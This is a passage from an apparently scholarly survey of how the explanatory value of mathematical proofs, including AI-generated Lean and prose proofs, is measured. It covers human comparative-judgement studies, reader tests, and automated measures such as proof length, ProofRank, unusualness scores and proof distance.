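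Verification probably made understanding easier. Fukui points out that mathematicians could start from a checked theorem and ask why a particular device works. Without a formal proof, readers first have to ask whether the argument works. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

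Two weeks is a short time by the standards of human proofs. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing accounts that filled in the details. One of the main accounts appeared in a journal only in 2008. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede may therefore have judged the Riemann proof too early when they complained, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that it gave people no insight.

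The four-colour theorem shows that a proved result can also go unexplained for decades. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal one in 2005, but Seymour was still looking for the "real" reason in 2016. The simpler proof had fewer cases, but it still worked by checking them. Sernau's shortening of the Riemann proof would likewise have helped readers little if it had only removed repetition without making the structure easier to find.

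Famous results also get explained faster, so these cases are a poor guide to AI-generated proofs in general. Many people had reasons to study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, and few are likely to attract that much interest. A proof can remain unexplained if nobody chooses to work on it, even when an explanation would be easy to find.

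These cases can't show how rewarding correctness affects a prover, because so little is known about the models' training. People's decisions also affected the results. Alpöge guided Claude for months, then chose to publish the code without the prose. Sernau also worked with Claude, and five days later had a proof less than a hundredth as long. The 17 million lines are therefore weak evidence of what Claude's training made it able to write, since nobody had yet seriously tried to get a shorter version.

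## Measuring explanatory value with human readers

When a mathematician calls a proof illuminating or says it explains nothing, that is usually one person's opinion of one proof. Pringsheim and Knopp, for example, seem to have disagreed about which proof made Kummer's test intelligible. Researchers have tried to get beyond individual opinions in two ways. Some ask many people which of two proofs explains a theorem better. Others give people a proof to read and test what they can do afterwards. The two methods can give different results, because a proof can seem clear to readers who learn little from it.

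### Scores from comparisons

Comparative judgement measures qualities that experts recognise but find hard to define, such as explanatory value. Judges see two items side by side, choose the one that has more of the quality, and repeat this with many other pairs. People are more consistent when they compare two things, such as which of two rooms is hotter, than when they estimate a value, such as a temperature in degrees. The method is based on the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to build a scale from such comparisons.

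A statistical model then turns the choices into scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, each proof i has a score βᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers proof i to proof j is

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

If the two scores are equal, each proof wins half the time. If i's score is higher by 1, dividing the top and bottom by e^βⱼ gives e/(e + 1), so i wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit the judges' choices.

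Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The judges think the proof with the top score explains better than the others in its set, but it may still explain badly.

### Nine proofs of one theorem

In 2021 Mejía Ramos and colleagues used this method to measure how well proofs explain. They took nine arguments from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*, all for the same theorem: if x is a real number and

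x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2,

then x = 1 or x = 4. Moving everything to the left gives x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0. The left-hand side is (x − 1)²(x − 4), which is zero only when x is 1 or 4.

The judges were 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. Each made 20 comparisons, for a total of 760. The researchers asked them which argument "best explains why the proposition holds" and told them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive it, in order to get judgements of the proofs themselves, in line with proof-based accounts.

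| Argument | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation in a few sentences | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
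| Two-column | Gives the same algebra as the elementary proof in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Finds the solutions from the polynomial's Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Uses a computer to find solutions at or very near 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

To measure how far the judges agreed, the researchers split the Auckland group in half at random, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the halves produced the same pattern, and 0 would mean their scores were unrelated. The average correlation over 1,000 random splits was 0.88. The Auckland and Rutgers scores correlated at 0.91, and splitting the combined group gave 0.95. Pure and applied mathematicians also agreed closely.

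The choice of arguments helped make these figures so high. The experimental argument doesn't show that the solutions are exactly 1 and 4, and it is debatable whether the visual one is a proof. Those two arguments account for about two thirds of the variance in the nine scores. Judges would probably agree less about nine sound proofs of similar quality, which is closer to what they would see if they compared several accepted proofs from an AI prover.

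### How the ranking compares with the theories

These mathematicians ranked the visual proof second from last, although philosophers often use pictures to illustrate what an explanatory proof is. The proof by contradiction came fourth, even though many philosophers think such proofs rarely explain, and Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, who both worked on the 2021 study, had predicted the same on psychological grounds. Under the model, a judge would prefer the proof by contradiction to the visual proof about 94% of the time.

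The researchers acknowledge that one example of each kind can't establish what is true of the kind in general. This picture requires the reader to follow a solid being cut up and rearranged. The staircase picture for 1 + 2 + … + n is much easier to understand and might have done better.

The comparison between the elementary and two-column proofs is more informative, because both use the same algebra: they split 9x into 5x + 4x and factor out x − 1. The elementary proof scored 1.70 higher, which means that a judge would choose it over the two-column version about 85% of the time. If a proof's explanatory value depended only on its mathematical argument, the two should have scored about the same.

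Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hindered the judges. Psychologists have found that guidance suited to beginners can hinder people who already know a subject. If so, the judges were thinking about readers despite the instructions. A defender of a proof-based account could reply that the judges failed to follow them. Either way, the scores measure the writing as well as the argument. Comparing only the ideas in two AI-generated proofs would require writing both up in the same style and at the same level of detail.

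The study also bears on Lange's view that it makes no sense to ask why an unremarkable result is true. The theorem about 1 and 4 looks roughly as unremarkable as his example of an integral that equals 4, but the judges had no trouble ranking its proofs. Lange could answer that the judges had to choose one proof from each pair and couldn't say that neither explained anything, so they may have agreed about which proofs were clearer.

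### Why ratings suggested disagreement

Earlier research had suggested otherwise. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and to rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate, but whether they found it beautiful made little difference.

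In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein asked a further 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof on 20 of these adjectives. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, pair each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line, and choose the line L and point P that are closest together. If L contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on L nearest to P, though one might be at the spot itself. The one nearer that spot would then be closer to the line joining P to the other one than P is to L. This contradicts the choice of P and L, so L contains exactly two of the points.

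The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs that its editors consider perfect. They call this one "simply the best". But 60% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics, and 32% rated it above. One group of 51 rated it highly for beauty, precision and usefulness, while a group of 36 gave it low scores on all four dimensions. Neither their field nor their career stage predicted their ratings. Inglis and Aberdein conclude that philosophers should not assume mathematicians share their opinion of an example. They add that Pringsheim may have been unusual in finding his own proof explanatory.

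Both sets of results can be true, because people use rating scales differently. If one reader gives three proofs 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, the readers disagree about every score but rank the proofs identically. A study of a single proof can't detect agreement about ranking.

The 2021 reliability figures also apply to groups, and averaging hides a lot of disagreement between individuals. If 15% of judgements favour the two-column proof over the elementary one, many pairs of judges will disagree, but almost any large group will rank the elementary proof higher.

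The 112 mathematicians also did not rate how explanatory the proof was, because "explanatory" was not among the 20 words. Inglis and Aberdein reasoned that disagreement about the four dimensions implies disagreement about any adjective that combines them. But the dimensions predict the use of "explanatory" rather poorly. If they are uncorrelated, they account for only about a third of the variation in how people applied the word. The rating study is therefore good evidence that mathematicians disagree when they rate beauty on an absolute scale, but weak evidence that they disagree about explanation.

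Comparisons have since also shown some agreement about beauty. When 31 mathematicians compared eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from the Book*, the scores from random halves of the group correlated at 0.64. In a doctoral thesis, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what beauty consists of. The same could be true of explanation, in which case a reliable ranking of proofs would not show which theory of explanation is right.

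Students and experts can agree about explanations. A team funded by the University of Auckland collected ten explanations by ten mathematicians. Sixteen mathematicians made 320 comparisons of them, and 32 undergraduates made another 320. Each group's scores were reliable and largely consistent with the other's. This fits the suggestion that human readers have enough in common to support general claims about what explains well. This agreement probably depends on the students knowing enough to follow the explanations, and they could not follow most research proofs.

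### Testing what readers can do

On Avigad's account, to understand a proof is to have certain abilities, so the natural way to measure understanding is to test for those abilities. Researchers in mathematics education often use a model that divides proof comprehension into seven parts, including knowing why each claim holds, summarising the main idea, working through the proof with an example, and using its method elsewhere.

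A tester could ask readers where the proof about points and lines uses the assumption that there are finitely many points. The proof uses it in choosing the smallest distance, which may not exist when there are infinitely many points. A reader could find the proof perfectly clear without noticing that it needs this assumption. The theorem is false without it, for example on an infinite square grid, where every line through two of the points passes through infinitely many others.

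However, every proof needs its own test, and good tests take a lot of work to write. Researchers in the United States developed 12 multiple-choice questions on a proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed one after another. The questions worked well there, but 143 students at an English university got only about four right on average, and their results on one question did not predict their results on the others well.

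The same students also summarised the proof in at most 40 words. Eleven judges, nearly all of them doctoral students in mathematics, made 1,573 comparisons between the summaries, with each comparison typically taking about 22 seconds. They favoured summaries that mentioned the number the proof constructs and the contradiction it leads to. Scores from random halves of the judges correlated at 0.73.

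But the summary scores correlated at only 0.28 with results on the more consistent test questions. Perhaps summarising a proof and answering questions about it are different skills, or perhaps 40 words are too few to reveal much. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, concludes that scores for such summaries reflect how well students understood the particular proof and are unrelated to their general mathematical performance. That would help anyone comparing proofs, since a measure that mostly picked out strong students would reveal little about the proofs they had read.

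Used this way, tests and summaries measure students, but researchers could also use them to measure a proof's explanatory value by randomly assigning readers to different proofs of the same theorem and comparing how well each group did.

### An experiment with Lean and a chatbot

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but compared two ways of studying a written proof rather than two proofs. Their software uses AI to produce a Lean version of a short written proof, then runs it on a number the reader chooses and shows the values at each step. Readers can also trace which earlier steps a claim depends on, or enter a number that violates one of the theorem's assumptions and see which step fails.

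Sixteen computer science undergraduates each studied one pair of theorems with this software and another pair with a plain written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. According to one of the theorems,

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1

is a perfect square for every whole number n. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. The proof multiplies the two outer factors, which gives n² + 3n, and calls this p. The two inner factors then multiply to p + 2, and p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².

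The students then answered questions from memory, scoring an average of 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the software and 1.67 after using the chatbot. They also described the proofs in their own words, and an instructor compared the descriptions without knowing which tool each student had used. The instructor preferred the descriptions written after using the software in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. The choice of tool made no clear difference to how well students put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order.

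One question asked students how to generalise the theorem about perfect squares. A student who had used the chatbot answered that it would still work if the products of the pairs differed by a constant and 1 was added at the end. But if the factors are two apart, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 is 106, which is not a square. Adding 16 instead gives 121, or 11². A student who had used the software wrote, correctly, that changing the spacing changes the number to add. Both students had understood that the factors should be paired, and the difference between them showed only on a question that went beyond the original theorem.

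The experiment was small, the proofs were short, and the novelty of the software may have made students try harder. They also explored more with it, looking at 10.8 examples on average, compared with 2.8 questions to the chatbot. The researchers did not test whether students remembered the proofs later or could apply them to new problems. The instructor's taste may also have affected the results. In one comparison, the instructor preferred a description full of formulas and called the other, which gave the main idea in words, imprecise. Another judge might have chosen the description in words, for the same reason that mathematicians chose the less detailed version of the proof about 1 and 4.

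### Seeming to understand

Students can like an explanation without learning more from it. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson created e-Proofs, videos with visual annotations that link each statement in a proof to the statements it relies on. Students liked e-Proofs, but Kambhamettu and colleagues note that the videos did not lead to measured improvements in comprehension.

In the experiment with Lean, students' impressions mostly matched their test results. Students rated their own success at 6.1 out of 7 with the software and 5.3 with the chatbot, and 13 of the 16 preferred the software. So a reader's impression is evidence of understanding, but it can't replace a test.

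In *Tracking the eye of the beholder*, Stewart, Singmann and colleagues asked one group of people to rate the quality of explanations and tracked the eye movements of another group reading the same explanations. The ratings strongly predicted how easily the second group processed the text. But a text that is easy to read may be misleading, like the false argument that the product of two sums of three squares is always a sum of three squares.

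The 2021 study did not test whether its judges had learned anything, and research mathematicians had little to learn about that theorem. A more informative study would ask judges to compare several proofs of a theorem, then teach each proof to a different group of students and test them on it. If students learned more from the proofs that the judges preferred, researchers could more confidently use comparisons in place of tests. None of the studies described here did this.

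### Research proofs and AI-generated proofs

None of these studies asked people to compare long research proofs, which is the main gap in the evidence. Many of the 255 mathematicians in the first rating study may have had a research proof in mind, but each rated a proof of their own choice, so their ratings can't show whether they would agree about the same one. Mejía Ramos and colleagues would expect less agreement about more complex or specialised proofs. The judges in their study all knew polynomials well and may have pictured the same typical student. Two number theorists with different specialities could know very different parts of the background needed for a proof about theta lifts, so the proof could explain its theorem to only one of them.

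Long proofs also make the method much slower. A judge can compare two 40-word summaries in half a minute but might need days to compare two research papers, and only a few people may be able to do it. First Proof, for example, had only two or three referees for each AI solution. Judges could compare summaries of the proofs instead, but they would then be evaluating the summaries rather than the proofs.

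None of these studies included AI-generated proofs either. Fluent writing might win over some judges, and others might mark a proof down because they believed an AI had written it. Mathematicians' judgements can depend on what they know about a proof's origin. In a repeat of the rating study, half of the 203 mathematicians were told that the proof about points and lines came from *Proofs from the Book*. The pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who were not. Researchers should therefore hide who or what wrote each proof, though habits such as citing many definitions may still reveal that an AI wrote it.

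### How many judgements a training set would need

Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that reliable scores take about ten judgements per item. A training set of 2,000 theorems with five proofs each would contain 10,000 proofs and need about 100,000 comparisons, each between proofs of the same theorem. If each mathematician made 20 comparisons, as in the 2021 study, that would take 5,000 mathematicians.

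At five minutes per comparison, which seems reasonable for short proofs, the work would take over 8,000 hours, or four to five years for one person working full time. A company could afford that. If each comparison took two hours, the work would take more than 100 work-years, and very few people would be qualified to do it.

Developers might not need an accurate score for every proof, but single judgements are noisy. When two scores differ by 1, judges pick the lower-scoring proof about 27% of the time. If they choose independently, a majority of three will pick it about 18% of the time, and a majority of nine about 7%. For proofs as close as the top two in the 2021 ranking, even a majority of nine would often get the order wrong.

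Telling which of two provers explains better takes far fewer judgements, because the errors on individual theorems tend to cancel out. With one comparison on each of 200 theorems, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so winning 60% of the comparisons would be good evidence that a prover's proofs explained better on the whole. In the experiment with Lean, each student's description appeared in only about five comparisons, so the individual scores were uncertain, but the difference between the two tools was still clear.

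Testing readers takes much more time than asking judges to compare proofs. Someone who has learned a theorem from one proof already knows it when reading another, so each proof needs its own readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two proofs, researchers need about 64 readers for each. If each of these 128 readers spends half an hour, testing one pair of proofs takes 64 hours, while ten five-minute comparisons take less than one. Researchers could test readers on a small sample of theorems to check that judges prefer the proofs from which readers learn more. For the rest of a training set, they would have to rely on comparisons, perhaps made by AI judges instead of people.

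## Measures computed from the proof

Mathematicians would need years to compare all the proofs in a large training set, but a program can measure each one in seconds. Developers therefore use proxy measures, quantities that are easy to compute and stand in for the quality they want. The most common is length. Others include the number of calculations, an estimate of how unusual the method is, and a comparison with known proofs.

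### Training a model to shorten proofs

Gu and colleagues built ProofOptimizer, a language model that rewrites a Lean proof to make it shorter. They measure length in tokens, which here are roughly the words and symbols of the code. The count ignores comments and treats a long name the same as a short one, so an author can use either to help the reader without increasing the measured length.

To get practice material, written solutions to problems were broken into steps, and each step was turned into a separate theorem. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 145,000 of these. In each round of training, the model being trained wrote four shorter versions of each proof, Lean checked them, and the shortest accepted version became the starting point for the next round. The model learned from the pairs in which the new proof was at most 80% as long as the old one.

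They also trained a version by reinforcement learning. If the original proof has length |x| and the new one has length |y|, the reward for an accepted proof that is no longer than the original is the fraction of the length removed:

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|.

The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, but describes it in words as the relative shortening. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40 scores 0.6. A proof that Lean rejects, or that is longer than the original, scores 0.

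With one attempt per proof, the reinforcement learning version shortened proofs by 64% on average on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, compared with 49% for the version trained only in rounds. With 32 attempts, the version trained only in rounds was slightly ahead, at 72% against 71%, because reinforcement learning had made the first version's attempts less varied.

The version trained in rounds gave the best results when it was run repeatedly, each time on the shortest proof so far. This cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. A model trained on shortened proofs, which averaged 85 tokens, also did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals, which averaged 147.

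ImProver, a 2024 forerunner of ProofOptimizer, prompted the general-purpose model GPT-4o to rewrite proofs and showed it what remained to be proved after each step. ImProver could shorten proofs written by people, but Gu and colleagues report that such methods don't work well on the very long proofs that provers trained with reinforcement learning produce.

### What shortening removes

Some shortening clearly helps readers. ProofOptimizer, for example, first runs a program that deletes tactics with no effect. Shortening can also lead to a better argument. *Par for the Proof* (2026), which describes an AI agent for compressing Lean proofs, found that the agent shortened proofs far more than a program making small local changes, because the program could not find ways to restructure a proof.

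Other cuts remove things that readers use. The early notes for the agent in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) recommend replacing a whole argument with one library lemma, removing intermediate claims that the proof uses only once, and dropping unneeded lines that restate the current goal. These changes shorten a proof, but the cited lemma may contain the main idea, and readers often rely on the intermediate claims and restated goals to follow a Lean proof.

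*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the shorter proof hides why the result is true. The lemma is that KDB proves everything that KD proves, where KD and KDB are two systems of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The original one-line proof applies a general library lemma and uses `aesop`, a tactic that searches for a proof by trying many rules, for the rest. A rewritten version is several times as long, but it states separately that every axiom of KD is also an axiom of KDB, which is why the lemma is true. In the original, the only sign of this is the word "subset" in the name of the library lemma.

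Another of their examples is the theorem that something belongs to the product of two sets exactly when it is a pair with one member from each. The original proof is about ten lines long, with a separate argument for each direction that gives the required pair explicitly. The shortened proof lists the relevant definitions and calls `aesop` and another general-purpose tactic, `simp_all`. Little is lost here because the theorem is routine, but the two calls would look much the same in a proof that depended on an interesting idea.

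The shortest proof may also be brute force. Gu and colleagues found several examples in which ProofOptimizer had replaced a quick argument with a shorter but much slower check of every case. These slow proofs disappeared when they minimised Lean's checking time instead of proof length. Minimising checking time would not rule out brute force for the calculator theorem, because a computer can check 16 numbers almost instantly.

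### When a few tactics are enough

Short proofs can be very readable in the style that Macbeth prefers, in which each tactic has a precise purpose. One of her examples is a competition problem from 1990, which asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) = 2/(x² − 10x − 69).

Her proof first clears the denominators. It then shows that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0 using a Gröbner basis calculation, which tests whether one polynomial equation follows from others. The positive solution is therefore 13. A reader knows what each step achieved and could confirm it with a computer algebra system. A call to `aesop` would take up no more space, but it would show only that some combination of rules had worked.

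This proof is short and clear, but it still doesn't show why such a complicated equation has such a simple answer. The reason is that x appears only in the expression x² − 10x. If we call that u, the equation becomes

1/(u − 29) + 1/(u − 45) = 2/(u − 69).

Clearing the denominators makes the u² terms cancel, which leaves u = 39. So x² − 10x − 39 = 0, which factorises as (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0. The substitution adds a step, which would count against the proof on a measure of length.

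Length is therefore a reasonable guide to which proof explains better when one is a padded copy of the other, but a poor guide when the arguments differ. Pressure to shorten proofs also favours whichever tactic hides the most reasoning. For the Riemann hypothesis, too, Sernau's readable edition is longer than the compact one.

### Other targets for rewriting

Several systems released in 2026 are designed to improve more than a proof's length. *Lean Refactor* (2026) can also reduce the time Lean takes to check a proof, or make the proof more likely to work in future versions of Lean. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes an agent for a set of 60 such tasks. Checking time and compatibility matter to people who maintain a library, but they have little to do with whether a proof explains its theorem.

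Ahuja and colleagues trained a small model for three separate targets: fewer tactics, fewer library results cited by name, and more independent subproofs. They say these are proxies that nobody has validated against reviewers' opinions of quality. A proof can easily meet the second target without being more self-contained, because `simp` can use many library facts that the author never names. Training for the third produced the longer proof about KD and KDB. Besides the useful claim about axioms, that proof restates the general library lemma as a separate claim, which raises the number of subproofs but gives the reader very little information.

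Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, argue against using any single number, because a length target rewards compression over meaningful lemmas and a lemma count rewards "fake modularity". Their system instead works as a person might. It picks out fragments of a finished proof, designs more general lemmas to replace them, proves those lemmas, and rebuilds the proof around them. Suppose a proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s gives the same three-line argument twice, once for each direction. A single lemma, applied once as stated and once with the sets swapped, could replace both arguments and would make the symmetry visible.

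They tested the system on 108 AI-generated proofs of Putnam problems, and an AI judge scored each result for structure, readability and other qualities. On the 12 problems from 2025, the system scored 4.27 against 3.96 for a strong baseline, although it removed fewer words. On the other 96, it scored higher than the baseline and also removed more words. So a rewrite can improve a proof, by this judge's scores, even if it doesn't shorten the proof much.

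### Five measures for prose proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that compares proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It contains 382 competition problems with known answers. Three of its measures apply to single proofs:

- Conciseness depends on how much of the text is padding. An AI model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the compressibility is the original number of words divided by the new number. A 300-word proof that shrinks to 150 words has a compressibility of 2.
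- Computational ease is how well the proof avoids heavy algebra, enumeration and checking of cases.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow, given the techniques it uses and the connections a reader has to make.

The other two measures describe a model. Diversity is the variety of methods in four attempts at the same problem. If a fraction pᵢ of the correct solutions uses method i, the diversity is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is 0 if all the solutions use one method and about 0.69 if they divide equally between two. Adaptivity is how often a model gives a correct proof by a method the user requests.

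Compressibility is a better measure than length because a hard problem may need a long proof. An AI judge compares two proofs of the same problem for computational ease and cognitive simplicity, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the judge's choices into ratings. An AI model rated 400 points higher than another wins about 73% of their comparisons.

| Model | Compressibility | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Requested methods carried out | Problems solved |
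|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.46 | 1609 | 1256 | 91% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.43 | 1636 | 1306 | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.51 | 1027 | 1169 | 52% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 2.78 | 829 | 1182 | 40% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.64 | 1414 | 1215 | 23% | 29% |

The models differ greatly in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses about three and a half times as many words as its arguments need, often because it restates the goal and then the result. The models differ much less in cognitive simplicity, where the top-rated of the 13 main models would beat the lowest-rated only 65% of the time.

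Models that solve more problems also tend to score higher on adaptivity (rank correlation 0.89), partly because a proof by the requested method counts only if it is correct. For the other four measures, the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.4, so a developer who selects models only for accuracy would have little control over these aspects of style. Qwen3.5, for example, solves the fewest problems of the 13 models but rates well for computational ease because it tends to look for elegant ideas in geometry where other models calculate.

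ProofRank compares two proofs only when both are correct. Dropping this condition lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rating for computational ease by 376 points, because its correct proofs were then compared with wrong arguments that looked very simple. Any measure of explanation needs the same safeguard. The false argument about sums of three squares, for example, is short, needs almost no calculation and is easy to follow.

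### Asking for a different style

A user can change a model's style by asking. Prompts for brevity had the largest effect. A strong one raised the typical model's conciseness rating by 1,114 points but lowered its accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points. Given this prompt, models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. A milder prompt raised the typical model's rating by 634 points and lowered its accuracy half as much.

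Asking for less calculation raised the typical rating for computational ease by 250 points, while asking for an easier proof raised the one for cognitive simplicity by only 66. Each request lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Asking for several methods in one answer raised the average number of different methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39, but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

These results suggest that models can often write a simpler proof than the one they give by default. They also show why asking for brevity is risky. The First Proof referees had already complained that AI-generated solutions passed too quickly over the hardest steps, and requesting fewer words seems to make that worse.

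### How well AI judges match people

Many of these results depend on an AI judge, so it matters how often the judge agrees with people. For ProofRank, three of its developers and one outsider with Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs. The AI judge agreed with the developers' preferences 85% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82% on computational ease. People agreed with one another about as often, 81% and 85% of the time. When an AI judge scored each proof on its own, from 0 to 10, it agreed with people only about 66% of the time. Comparisons thus seem to work better than ratings for AI judges, as they do for mathematicians.

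People agreed on which proof was more concise only 58% of the time, because proofs were wordy in different ways and each person noticed different padding. Compressibility matched their preferences 60% of the time, which is about as high as their disagreement allows. Choosing the proof with fewer words matched their preferences 42% of the time.

Other studies provide less evidence. Fu and colleagues compared their AI judge with a human review of 28 problems. The AI and human reviewers preferred the same system's proof on 75% of the problems, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

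These results are encouraging for competition problems, where the judge and the people probably know all the mathematics involved. They provide little evidence about research proofs. The outsider compared only 22 pairs for each quality, and most of the remaining judgements came from people who had designed the measures and discussed them together.

### Unusual methods

A mathematician facing hundreds of AI-generated proofs might want to know which ones contain an unexpected idea. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) describes a program that estimates how unusual a proof's method is compared with what Mathlib contained before the proof was added.

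The program first lists the library results that a proof term uses and groups them into families, such as facts about one kind of space. It then finds 32 earlier theorems with similar statements and checks which families their proofs used. From this, and from the rest of the earlier library, it estimates a probability qᵢ for each family i. The proof's score is

S = Σ wᵢ × (−log qᵢ),

where the weight wᵢ is smaller for results that many proofs use. A family with weight 1 adds about 0.7 to the score if its probability was one half, and about 6.9 if its probability was one in a thousand.

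Three topologists then judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route. The program matched the majority on 53 pairs, or 70%. The topologists were unanimous on only 49, so the question was often hard. A language model used as a judge matched the majority on 60 pairs, but with so few pairs its lead over the program could be chance. When the model repeated the whole test, its answers changed on 17 of the 100 items, which included some repeats. The program's scores don't vary between runs, and a user can see which families produced them.

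Somani paid each topologist in the study $1,500 for about two hours of judging, and had to exclude a fourth who spent about seven seconds on a typical pair.

Somani says that the score does not measure explanation. The algebraic proof about calculator numbers would score low however well it explains the result, because it uses only ordinary arithmetic. A proof that took a pointless detour through an obscure theory would get a high score. An unusual method may even explain less to most readers, because they know less about it. The score would be more useful for deciding which proofs in a large batch deserve an expert's time.

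### The distance between two proofs

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 possible measures of how different two proofs of the same theorem are, using several proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel cannot measure this difference because its logic treats all proofs of a statement as equal.

Euclid's proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result can't be on the list. For 2, 3, 5 and 7, the result is 211, which is prime. Christian Goldbach's proof uses the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, where each term after the first is found by subtracting 1 from the previous term, squaring the result and adding 1. No two terms share a prime factor, so each supplies a new prime, and the first one missing from the list 2, 3, 5, 7 is 17. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof defines a topology on the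 whole numbers, which is a rule for which sets count as open. It shows that if there were only finitely many primes, a certain finite set would be open, which is impossible in this topology.

Most people would say that Goldbach's proof is more like Euclid's than Furstenberg's is. The measures that best matched this intuition compare everything the proofs depend on, directly or through other results. One is Jaccard similarity, which Li and colleagues also used to compare citation lists. Nikolaou calculated it for 19 Lean proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2, and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. Compared with a standard proof of the same theorem, rewritten versions scored 1.00 on average, related proofs 0.66 and very different ones 0.45. Comparing the text of the code worked badly, giving the very different proofs a slightly higher similarity than the related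 ones. Nikolaou decided which proofs counted as related or very different, and no panel of mathematicians has checked that classification yet.

Another group of measures gave the opposite result. These treat a proof as a procedure that takes a list of primes and produces a prime not on it. Furstenberg's proof produced the same prime as Euclid's on all 1,024 lists tested, including 211 for the list 2, 3, 5, 7. So Furstenberg's topological proof also contains Euclid's number. This match depends on taking the first suitable member of a sequence at a step where any large enough member would do. Taking the second gives 13 rather than 7 for the list 2, 3. Even so, someone who knows the connection understands both proofs better than someone who has only read each of them.

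The most promising use of proof distance for explanation is Nikolaou's suggestion to find the human proof closest to an AI-generated one and line the two up. Readers could then rely on the familiar argument where the proofs match and concentrate on where they differ. This would fit Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's view that a proof explains by connecting with what readers already know.

A small distance does not make a proof explanatory, since the nearest human proof might be a check of 16 cases. A large distance doesn't mean that the idea is new, either. One of the Lean proofs cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument, yet its similarity to Euclid's proof written out in full was only 0.66, while Goldbach's proof scored 0.88. Another cites the theorem that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, whose proof in Mathlib relies on there being infinitely many primes. The Lean proof is valid,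 but a reader who took that theorem as an independent reason for the result would be misled.

### The calculator proofs as a test

None of these studies scored the two proofs about calculator numbers, but it is fairly clear how the proofs would score on most of the measures.

| Measure | Proof it would probably favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length in Lean | Case by case | A single `decide` finishes it |
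| Compressibility | Neither | Both can be written without padding |
| Computational ease | Algebraic | It replaces 16 divisions with one factorisation |
| Cognitive simplicity | Case by case | It requires only division |
| Unusual methods | Neither | Both use ordinary arithmetic |
| Proof distance | Neither | It compares the two without ranking them |

Computational ease is the only one of these measures that favours the explanatory proof. It captures part of Lange's objection to checking cases one by one. But it would also favour a proof that cites a general theorem to show that √12 is irrational, since that proof involves no calculation.

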